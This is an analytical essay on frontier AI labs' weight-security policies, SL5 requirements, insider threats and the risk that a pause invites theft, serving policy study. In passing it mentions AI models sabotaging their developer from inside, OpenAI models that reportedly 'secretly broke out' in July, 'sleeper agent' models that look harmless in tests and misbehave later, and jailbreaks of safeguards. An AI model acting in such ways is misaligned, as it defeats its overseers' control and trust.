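Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's central commitment was that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. ASL-3 applied to models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect model weights from most attackers. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. Anthropic planned to deal with state attackers at ASL-4, a level it had not yet specified.

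In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard further. It had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round its safeguards) than through theft. For AI research, its main worry was that a model would sabotage the company from inside.

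A critic suspected that Anthropic had made this change at the last minute because it couldn't meet the old standard. The critic added that many attackers can hack an insider, so a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible for weapons, since the danger grows with the number of people who have access. It works much less well for a slowdown, because a single theft by a well-equipped rival may be enough to end the lead. An employee working for that rival's government is an obvious candidate to carry out the theft.

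On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the promise to halt. It argued mainly that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused while others continued with weak protections, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

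But the old policy already had an exception for this case. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Even the July 2026 version describes one company pausing while reckless rivals race ahead as a situation that "has not yet arisen". Before the revision, the critic of the insider exclusion had predicted that companies would probably abandon their more expensive security plans, since all their policies allowed it.

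The revision matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Previously, it had to stop unless it could identify a careless rival. Now it commits to delay in only two cases. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold in the table. In the second, it has strong evidence that every such competitor has its risks under control, and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies, and the revised policy then favours continuing.

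Anthropic added some checks. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models also being dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These checks make it harder for the company to proceed without notice, but they don't require it to stop.

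In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The six-week delay it announced in November shows that a company can pause without a strict rule. However, rivals and governments can plan around a promise much more easily than around a decision that depends on the company's judgement at the time.

### OpenAI's halt rule in practice

OpenAI kept its promise to halt, which became relevant in 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that the company had not yet worked out what safeguards and security a critical model would need.

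After warning about Astra on 7 August, OpenAI set stricter controls, including encryption and better protection for weights, and paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. In later tests by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and judged the safeguards good enough for release. By then the company had restarted its largest training run. It released the model on 3 September (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning.

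The rule probably had some effect. OpenAI reported that stronger security for its research had caused "great cost and delays", although it was also responding to the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI wrote the new standard itself, decided when its security met that standard, and let some work on Astra continue in the meantime. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, as its models began to reach the thresholds. A company that can define the standard after the model exists has a strong incentive to choose one it can meet quickly.

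The release safeguards also mainly addressed dangers other than theft. The two routes to severe cyber harm that OpenAI named for Astra were misuse by malicious people and harmful actions by the model itself. In tests that tried to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals make a release safer but give little protection after a theft, because a thief can run the weights without OpenAI's monitoring and retrain the model to refuse less.

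### The proposal to require SL5

Some people outside the companies want a stricter rule that would require a developer to have SL5 by the time AI makes its research staff as productive as if they worked ten times faster. One estimate is that this would speed up AI progress about threefold. If so, the rule would take effect between Anthropic's threshold, a twofold speed-up, and OpenAI's, a fivefold one. The comparison is rough because the companies measure from different starting points.

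The forum commenter who proposed the standard of an 80 to 90% chance of resisting theft for two years wanted SL5 for weights first. Soon afterwards, developers would need equally strong protection for algorithmic insights and against unauthorised use of the model on their own machines. For example, a foreign agency that broke into a developer's cluster could use the model there for weapons research without copying it. The commenter acknowledged that full protection against states might matter less if chips or other bottlenecks kept overall progress well below tenfold, but still favoured SL5.

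This rule fits the threat to a slowdown better than any of the companies' own rules, because it covers a state's most determined attempts. It is also much harder to keep. A company that hadn't started preparing early would have to pause for years, and its competitors' progress would add to the pressure to break the rule.

The critic of the insider exclusion suggests making this pressure visible by having each company state what security it would adopt if it had no competitors. A company that settled for less would admit it and call for all frontier developers to improve together. Governments could then see which requirements companies consider necessary but can't meet alone because of competition, though the statements themselves wouldn't protect any weights.

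Anthropic's rewritten policy partly follows this suggestion. It recommends that the industry adopt security of about SL4 for the most dangerous capabilities, and admits that Anthropic can't promise to meet that level alone. The company has also started ambitious research projects on how to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. This approach is more candid than a promise with a broad exception, but the projects only commit Anthropic to look for stronger security and don't require it to wait until that security is in place.

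### What the law requires

Companies would find strict rules easier to follow if their competitors had to follow them too. In the June 2026 essay accompanying Anthropic's legislative proposals, Amodei called for binding rules modelled on the regulation of aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for the ability to automate research that worsens those risks. Developers would also have to meet strong security standards for protecting model weights, and work with the government to defend against major threats.

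The proposed power would let the government block the deployment of an unsafe model. A company that lost permission to release a model could still keep it in a poorly protected data centre or use it to train the next one. Amodei accepted that governments might later need more aggressive measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

The state laws that Anthropic has supported, in California, New York and Illinois, are mainly about transparency. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights, but the law lets each company choose its level of security. The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Depending on how regulators interpret it, "adequate" could mean anything from protection against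 criminals to protection against states. Amodei described an executive order from the Trump administration as an incremental move towards a greater role for government.

A law that makes companies keep their promises can also encourage them to promise less. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its own policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices met the Californian and European requirements, but kept its *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for handling the most serious risks. This separation may help the companies deal with different laws, but it could also make their more ambitious safety goals harder to enforce.

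### Whether these rules could secure a slowdown

Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead comes closest, because it tells the company to spend that lead on safety. Anthropic would hold back a highly capable model until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, which by its own recommendations probably includes security of about SL4. But the commitment ends if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead. If *L* is the lead in months and *Y* is the time needed to reach the required security, then

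length of the delay = min(*Y*, *L*)

This example assumes that security is the last requirement Anthropic meets and that its lead keeps shrinking in the meantime. If the lead were nine months and security took six, the company would have three months left to work with adequate protection. If security took 18 months, the commitment would lapse after nine, when the lead was gone and the security work was half finished. Researchers could still use those nine months to make the model safer, unless someone stole it first.

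A theft of Anthropic's model would undermine the commitment whether or not the company noticed. If Anthropic discovered that a capable rival had the model, it would no longer have a clear lead and could resume development. An undetected theft would leave Anthropic waiting while the thief moved ahead.

OpenAI's halt doesn't end automatically when a rival catches up, but OpenAI can lower the standard if that rival is less careful. Google DeepMind's levels are only recommendations. None of the three companies has a rule that would reliably stop a determined state from stealing its weights throughout a long pause. The rules are more useful for release decisions, where a company can test a model's refusals and monitoring before release and withdraw the model if they fail.

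A rule to secure a slowdown would have to take effect before the training run that produces the dangerous model. It would also have to require companies to defend against states and the people they recruit, and require someone outside each company to check that the company meets the standard. The law that Amodei outlined in November has some of these features, but to secure a pause it would also need to stop training at any company whose security fell short.

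## How secure AI developers are, and what stronger security would take

A law that stopped training at any company unable to withstand hacking by a foreign state would stop it at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the latest public estimates. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed the two companies at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

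Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. An outside assessor can miss controls that a company keeps secret, but it can also miss weaknesses. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. But Anthropic had conceded the main point in August, when its own risk report said that its current safeguards could not stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown flaws. The report added that no frontier developer could stop them.

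The gap between SL3 and SL5 is large because an SL5 developer has to withstand attackers with a thousand times the budget. Progress up the scale has also been slow. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a speaker who had worked on Anthropic's security team guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart gave a similar estimate in May 2025, but thought a few labs might be starting on SL4 and others were far behind. If all these estimates are about right, the leading companies have climbed less than one level in almost three years. However, the estimates come from different people using different information, and a company can improve a great deal without reaching the next level.

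An AI developer that falls short of SL3 is at risk even if no state attacks it. The 2024 talk described how Lapsus$, a loose group whose members the speaker thought were only slightly older than teenagers, stole source code and 71,000 employees' login details from the chipmaker Nvidia. The group got in by tricking people and did not need any previously unknown software flaws. A rival company willing to break the law could hire better hackers than Lapsus$.

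### Whether spies are already inside

Harris and Harris (2025) called all the American frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party) in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the firm Gladstone AI. They had spent a year on the subject and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former state hackers. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

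Outsiders can't check most of this, because many of the sources are anonymous and the published version has redactions. Poor security at the labs is also central to Harris and Harris's case that any national project to build superintelligence should start with secure facilities. The public incidents they list are less dramatic than their conclusion. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer took trade secrets, and a state-backed group stole a Microsoft key that opened encrypted cloud data. None of these, as they describe them, involved the weights of a frontier model. They also acknowledge that most labs had improved their security somewhat since the earlier investigation.

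Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, gave a similar account in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He said security staff at the companies had told him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already", and that China could take something if it really wanted to. They saw their job as making theft difficult and annoying. This account is second-hand, and Kokotajlo named neither the staff nor their employers. The word "probably" also suggests that they were assuming a break-in rather than describing one they had found. Still, they know the defences well, though some may also want bigger budgets. The two accounts may share sources, since both rely on private conversations with people at a few companies.

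"Penetrated" could mean that one employee passes on gossip, that hackers can read office email, or that hackers can copy the weights whenever they like. Only the last would end a company's lead on the first day of a pause. Nobody has proved that weights were stolen from these companies, but according to the 2024 talk, most targets on leaked lists from America's National Security Agency (NSA) never appeared in public reports of attacks.

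If a state might already be able to copy the weights, a developer should expect much less time from a pause. With a nine-month lead and a theft rate of 1% a month, a developer would get 8.6 usable months on average. If there were also a 20% chance that a thief already had a copy, the average would fall to 6.9 months, and at 50% it would fall to 4.3. Better defences during the pause can't recover that time, so a developer would do well to search its systems for intruders before pausing.

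### What friendly hackers reached in 2026

Firmer evidence comes from people who broke in and then told the company. On 25 July 2026, three people from the startup Hacktron got into OpenAI under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. According to Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, they reached several employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through them, the company's software. *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (Express Tribune, 2026) specifies that they got into its internal code repository. OpenAI paid them $6,500 and says it has fixed the problems.

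Neither account of the breach mentions access to model weights, so it is better evidence about the security of algorithmic insights than about the security of weights. A spy who reached the same repository might have learned something about how OpenAI trains its models, depending on how much of the code the user accounts involved could open. The team had no reason to go further once it had proof, so the breach doesn't show whether the team could have reached the weights or whether OpenAI would have caught it trying.

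Anthropic had a similar scare. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that friendly hackers had got into the company's internal Slack messaging system through flaws in other companies' products. Research staff at both companies rely heavily on Slack, so an intruder could pick up ideas there without breaking into a protected server. Mowshowitz noted that friendly testers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, which was why the hacks had done no major damage.

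These breaches make Harjas's argument that a state could steal the companies' secrets very plausible, at least for code and conversations. They are weaker evidence that a state could steal the weights, because a company with insecure office systems can still guard a few servers well. But the people who run those servers also use the office systems, so an intruder might be able to get from the office systems to the servers.

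### What SL5 would require

Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Phil Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology. The group has about 40 people from across the industry. In May 2025, it aimed to give American labs the option of deploying SL5 within three years.

SL5 begins with isolating the machines that hold the weights. They would have no connection to outside networks, and anything researchers moved in or out would have to pass strict checks. Thiergart argues that companies also need to make their systems radically simpler, because each extra component gives an attacker another way in. That is difficult for a lab whose researchers use hundreds of outside programs, some written by a single volunteer. Writing replacements in-house removes the risk that an outsider has tampered with them, but a new program with few users may contain flaws that would have been found and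 fixed years ago in a popular one.

The people with access would need much closer vetting. Governments usually rely on security clearances and on telling each person as little as possible. Thiergart doubts that either would work in its usual form. American clearances take too long, many of the labs' technical staff are foreign citizens whom the companies can't replace, and extreme secrecy between teams would reduce productivity too much. Engineers also don't want to move to a remote desert site to work beside the data centre. The companies would need a new vetting system that was faster than a clearance and open to trusted foreigners. They would also have to treat their AI models as possible insider threats and monitor them accordingly.

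Hardware is harder still to secure, because a company can't easily inspect everything it buys. According to Harris and Harris, American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, some of which a spy could alter for surveillance or sabotage. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. The 2024 talk cited the F-35 fighter as a warning, because China obtained many of its designs by breaking into less secure contractors and working from there towards better protected ones. Thiergart doesn't think the companies have the years it would take to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so she would instead add other protections that limit what a compromised part can do.

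A developer also has to keep few copies of the weights, but serving millions of customers means running copies on many machines, often in several data centres. In 2025 Thiergart considered it an open question whether a company could run models for customers at SL5 at all. A pause would make it easier to limit copies, since the company could keep its newest model in one isolated building and earn money from older ones.

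The speaker in the 2024 talk guessed, without much confidence, that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. Rosen wants Washington to help by sharing classified threat assessments and lending its own specialists.

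### Which parts have to start early

The Task Force is aiming for SL5 by 2028, but RAND estimated in 2024 that it would take up to five years of research, which would put it nearer 2029. In 2025, Thiergart believed that the infrastructure had to be ready in one to two years and that the effort was already about three years late.

Anthropic has published some of its own experience in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive, but it went ahead with a trial. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, run real workloads there to measure the loss of productivity, and looked into which systems would take longest to change. The trial did not include physical security of the same standard. Anthropic planned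 to start running some models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, but thinks AI could plausibly automate all the work of large research teams, including AI researchers, as soon as early 2027. The models most worth stealing could then exist several months before the improvements are finished. The improvements are also many small repairs rather than the complete isolation of SL5.

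Physical security measures have the longest lead times. Harris and Harris wrote that companies can't add security to a finished data centre, because essential equipment takes years to obtain and chip designs can't change quickly. A developer that wants an isolated site in 2028 therefore has to choose the land, suppliers and building plans well before then. In October Anthropic added physical security to its goals because it was starting to build its own data centres, which is the easiest time to plan for it. A new vetting system also needs an early start, since somebody has to design it and then check thousands of people.

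Another slow measure, recommended in RAND's report, is special hardware that would hold the weights and let out only a model's answers. Nobody had built a version suited to frontier models when the report was written. Once a company has somewhere isolated to work, it can fairly quickly cut the number of people with access, delete spare copies of the weights and close outside connections. Software repairs fall in between, since a company can begin them now and expect AI to speed up the rest.

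### How much research time security uses up

Rosen told the Financial Times that isolation, tighter control of suppliers and restricted staff access could all slow AI development. These measures would also slow safety research, perhaps even more. Much current safety work involves experimenting on the strongest available model to see how it misbehaves, so many people need broad access to it. Under strict security, researchers have to wait for permission to run experiments, see fewer of their colleagues' results and may be unable to export large amounts of data. Research into a model's inner workings is especially affected, because the data it produces can reveal the weights. Researchers might also have to stop using the newest models as assistants.

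During a pause, the cost to capability research doesn't matter much, since the company has stopped that work on purpose. The cost to safety research comes straight out of what the pause was meant to provide. If security slows this research by a fraction *s*, then

safety work done = (1 − *s*) × usable lead

For a company with a nine-month lead, cutting the theft rate from 10% a month to 1% raises the average usable lead from 5.9 months to 8.6. If the stronger security also slows safety research by 20%, the company does as much safety work in those 8.6 months as it used to do in 6.9, so the slowdown offsets 1.7 of the 2.7 months gained. If it slows research by 40%, the company does only 5.2 months' worth of work, less than with its old security.

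Improving security increases total safety work only if it slows research by less than a certain amount. The table gives that limit for two lengths of lead, using the same formula for usable lead as before. All the theft rates are assumptions.

| Fall in monthly theft rate | Largest worthwhile slowdown, nine-month lead | Largest worthwhile slowdown, three-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 10% | 48% | 66% |
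| From 10% to 3% | 25% | 56% |
| From 3% to 1% | 8% | 27% |

A company with very weak security should accept almost any inconvenience to improve it. Moving to the strictest measures is worthwhile for a nine-month pause only if they barely slow researchers, but a government planning a three-year slowdown could accept losing up to a quarter of researchers' productivity. Anthropic's tests of productivity therefore matter as much as its tests of security. If they showed that working in isolation was only 5% slower, even a short pause would justify the strictest measures, but at 30% slower, a company planning a short pause would do better to stop at an intermediate level.

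The calculation includes only the work a company finishes before a theft and leaves out what the thief does afterwards. Someone who thinks a stolen model could cause a catastrophe would accept a larger loss of speed than the table allows.

Strict security also slows a company down before a pause begins. If a company worked under full SL5 restrictions for a year and advanced 20% more slowly, it would lose 2.4 months of its lead to rivals that continued at full speed. That supports Stein-Perlman's idea of preparing to switch to SL5 quickly, with the buildings and hardware ready but the tightest restrictions not yet in force. The risk is that the company switches too late, after a thief has already copied the model.

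### AI as a burglar and a locksmith

Models that find flaws in software can help people exploit or repair them, so AI could raise or lower the theft rates in these examples. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns attackers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 and concludes that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. AI helped at every stage of an attack, not only in finding new flaws. All of these attackers used Anthropic's less capable models. The company found no malicious activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards.

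Hacktron's team used Claude too. Matt Fredrikson, who heads the AI security company Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that anybody could break into a company like OpenAI with such tools for $200 a month, according to Сизов. That is probably an exaggeration, since the three people at Hacktron were professionals. But an SL3 company should be able to keep out ten experts, and Hacktron's team was much smaller than that. The July escape from OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), involved no human attacker.

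Safeguards on American models protect against this only while attackers lack an equally good model without them. In September, Anthropic reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making Zhipu's models look dangerous. If the comparison is right, defenders had roughly half a year between the first signs of Mythos's abilities in March and the release of a comparable model that attackers could run privately.

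AI may also weaken the encryption that protects weights as they move between machines. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal reported. American officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). But spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A model stolen this way would normally be out of date by the time they could decrypt it, but during a pause lasting years it might still be the best in the world.

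AI can also help defenders find weaknesses quickly. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the company's safeguards and compared it with the people who had entered its bug bounties. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, and it took one or two days where the people had taken weeks or months. However, these tests concerned the filters that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons, so they aren't evidence that AI makes model weights harder to steal.

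AI could also watch for problems that people overlook. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, mentions a gap in one of Anthropic's misuse filters that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic wants to have complete records of its important development work by January 2027 and to have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage by people or models. If that works, it would help most against insiders and against intruders already on the network.

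AI's help to attackers is currently better documented than its help to defenders, because investigators have described real attacks, while most of the evidence for defence comes from companies' tests and plans. That doesn't prove that attackers gain more, since break-ins that fail because an AI model had already found the flaw go unreported. Defenders can also search their own code with models that attackers don't yet have. A pause could erode that advantage, because if a company stops improving its best model, the makers of downloadable models have time to catch up. Defenders would need to find and fix most of the flaws before that happens.

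## Whether a pause attracts theft and insider leaks

If a company stops improving its best model, a stolen copy stays as good as the company's own, whereas in a race the copy falls behind within months. Some people conclude that a leading company would attract more theft if it paused.

### How fast a stolen model goes out of date

The size of this effect depends on how fast AI is improving, which METR tracks with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

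If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a copy that is *a* months old trails a racing leader by a factor of

gap = 2^(*a*/*d*)

Suppose a thief copies a model that can handle 27-hour tasks, about the longest that METR has reported for public models. Six months later, a leading lab that kept racing would have a model that handles tasks of about 86 hours, while one that had paused would still be level with the thief.

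The table gives the gap for METR's rate and for two slower rates, which are assumptions.

| Age of the stolen copy | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months | Leader paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | No gap |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | No gap |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times | 2 times | No gap |

These figures compare task lengths, so a threefold gap doesn't mean that the leader's model is three times as capable overall. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons for other kinds of work to vary enormously. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less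 than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the six-month gap between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. If AI's usefulness in real research grows that slowly, a stolen model stays valuable for a long time even in a race, so a pause adds less to the incentive to steal one.

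A rival can also build its own model instead of stealing one. Suppose it is nine months behind and keeps up its pace. If the leader races, stealing the newest model saves the rival nine months of work whenever the theft happens. If the leader pauses, the saving shrinks as the rival catches up, and after half a year it is only three months. A thief therefore stays level with the leader for longer during a pause, but the theft doesn't save more work. For such a rival, theft is most tempting at the start of a pause, when the company has had the least time to improve its security. The temptation doesn't fade in the same way for a criminal group that could never build the model itself.

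A pause also reduces the number of thefts needed to keep up with the leader. One successful theft is enough if the leader has paused, but staying within three months of a racing leader for a year would mean copying a new model about every three months, and each break-in would give the company another chance to notice.

### Why spies might try harder during a pause

A pause gives attackers time to study systems that may not change much. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that states can find dozens of previously unknown software flaws a year, and that such flaws go undetected for seven years on average. A flaw that a spy agency found before a pause could easily stay unpatched until the pause ended.

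Spies can also learn from a pause announcement which model to go after and roughly how long they have. If the company says it stopped because the model is dangerously capable, it confirms that the model is worth stealing. How much the announcement increases the risk of theft depends on how hard spies are already trying. Situational Awareness predicted that AI would become the top priority of every intelligence agency once governments understood what was at stake. An agency that already makes AI its top priority can't increase its effort much further in response to an announcement.

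Rivals may also fear what the leader will do when the pause ends. The leader may say it is making its model safe, but rivals can't see whether it is secretly preparing to automate its research. A stolen copy would let them check and give them some insurance. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* adds that better security makes losing the race worse, because the loser can no longer count on stealing the winner's model.

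A frightened rival that can't copy the model might try to damage it instead. Thiergart expects the incentives for sabotage to rise steeply as AI takes over AI research, even if China has caught up or moved slightly ahead. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* describes "sleeper agent" models, which researchers trained to appear harmless in safety tests and misbehave later. A saboteur who planted such behaviour early in a pause could ruin much of the safety work that followed.

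This fear is less likely to lead to theft if the rival can verify the pause, and even less likely if the leader has also agreed to limits on what happens after the pause. Theft is more likely if the leader pauses alone and plans to let its model take over AI research as soon as the safety work is done.

### What a paused company can do to protect its model

A pause also makes some kinds of protection easier. A company that isn't training a successor model needs fewer copies of the weights and fewer people with access to them, and its engineers have more time to fix flaws. It can change its software less often, which reduces the chance of installing an update that a spy has tampered with.

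The company could even put the weights on disks in a vault. Isolation doesn't guarantee safety, since states have broken into isolated systems before. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* mentions the Stuxnet attack, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars and damaged equipment at an isolated Iranian nuclear site. But Stuxnet's makers only had to get a small program in, whereas a thief has to get terabytes out. An unplugged disk can't run a malicious program, so the thief would have to reach it physically or recruit someone who could.

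How many of these measures a company can use depends on what it wants to do with the model during the pause.

| Use of the model during the pause | What becomes safer | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it, and the company stores it offline | No servers or users have access | The disks, the people who guard them and any forgotten copies |
| A small team studies it on isolated machines | Fewer copies and fewer people with access | The team's accounts and the results it takes out |
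| Thousands of copies do safety research | Rivals can't distil it as customers | The large computing clusters and the staff who run them |
| Customers keep using it while training stops | Engineers have more time for security | Most of what was exposed before, including the model's outputs |

Storing the model offline is the safest option, but it prevents researchers from experimenting on the model to make it safer. They can do some of that work with a small team and a few copies. OpenAI took a version of this approach in the summer of 2026 by moving its safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first.

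A pause is harder to secure if AI does most of the safety work. Aschenbrenner expects the clusters that run models to be much larger than those that train them, and he worries that they will be less well protected. He also expects companies to feel overwhelming pressure to run automated researchers on them. A company that used its lead to run thousands of automated safety researchers could therefore have more copies of its best model in use during the pause than before it.

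### Which insiders a pause might provoke

Spies can get around many of these defences with the help of someone inside the company. Insiders help for different reasons, and a pause strengthens some reasons more than others.

Insiders have a financial motive to sell secrets whether or not there is a pause. Aschenbrenner warned that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to anyone who knows an American lab's secrets. A pause might increase the temptation if it reduced the value of employees' shares. Stealing documents also takes little skill. According to an indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, a Google engineer pasted the company's code into Apple Notes, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. This method wouldn't work for terabytes of model weights.

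A foreign agency can coerce an engineer by threatening the engineer or their family, whatever the engineer thinks of the pause and whether or not the company is still training models. A long pause gives the agency more time to find somebody vulnerable.

Some employees may think the pause is a mistake. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. An engineer who agreed with Bessent would have little reason to help China. But the engineer might pass secrets to an American competitor that was still building, or take a job there, and China might then steal the secrets from the competitor.

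Other employees may object to one company holding the technology alone. In *Hot Take*, Jordan argues that if nobody could steal a trained model, whichever company or country first built human-level AI could dominate everyone else. Jordan only questions whether better lab security is a good idea, but an employee with the same worry could give the model to a rival. A pause might increase that worry if the company kept its strongest model for internal use and told outsiders little about it. Sharing control with outsiders could ease it, but would also give more people access.

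A pause should leave fewer employees alarmed that their company won't slow down. It may not satisfy them if it covers only part of the company's research or ends after a few weeks.

An alarmed employee can resign, criticise the company or report a danger to a regulator without revealing weights, code or training methods that a rival could use. Companies have good reason to allow these lawful forms of warning, because an employee who can't raise a concern openly may be more tempted to leak.

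### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave such a warning on 8 September 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and published seven posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). He wrote that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

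Coxon knew things a rival would want, since he had spent three years working on the stage of training that gives a model much of its ability. But neither paddo nor Huamani reports that he took files or revealed technical secrets. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead companies to do so later.

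The warning had some effect even though nothing was leaked. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, although his plan for pacing AI, published the day before, rejected a halt to training.

Coxon also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Generous pay may therefore do little to restrain employees who act on their beliefs. His case can't show how often alarmed employees warn people openly, because those who leak in secret try to stay unknown.

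### The atomic spies

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that insiders with strong beliefs can secretly leak a project's work. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at its Los Alamos laboratory from 1944 as part of the British delegation. In 1950 he confessed to giving the Soviet Union top secret information about nuclear weapon design, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*, a review of a book by Frank Close, reports that Fuchs justified this by saying the science was too important to belong to one faction. Close believes that the Soviet bomb project was based on what Fuchs passed on.

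Theodore Hall was 19 when he gave the Soviets the secret of implosion, which sets off a bomb by crushing its core. *Atomic spies* attributes this to his socialist views and his wish to prevent an American monopoly on atomic weapons. Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs* describes Hall's material as mainly confirming what Fuchs had delivered. Confirmation from a second source may still have helped Soviet scientists decide which information to trust.

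Estimates of how much time these spies saved the Soviet Union are rough. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates of about two years for Fuchs and other scientists who spied without seeking money. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, gives one to two years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. If these estimates are right, the American lead would otherwise have lasted five to six years, and the spies shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

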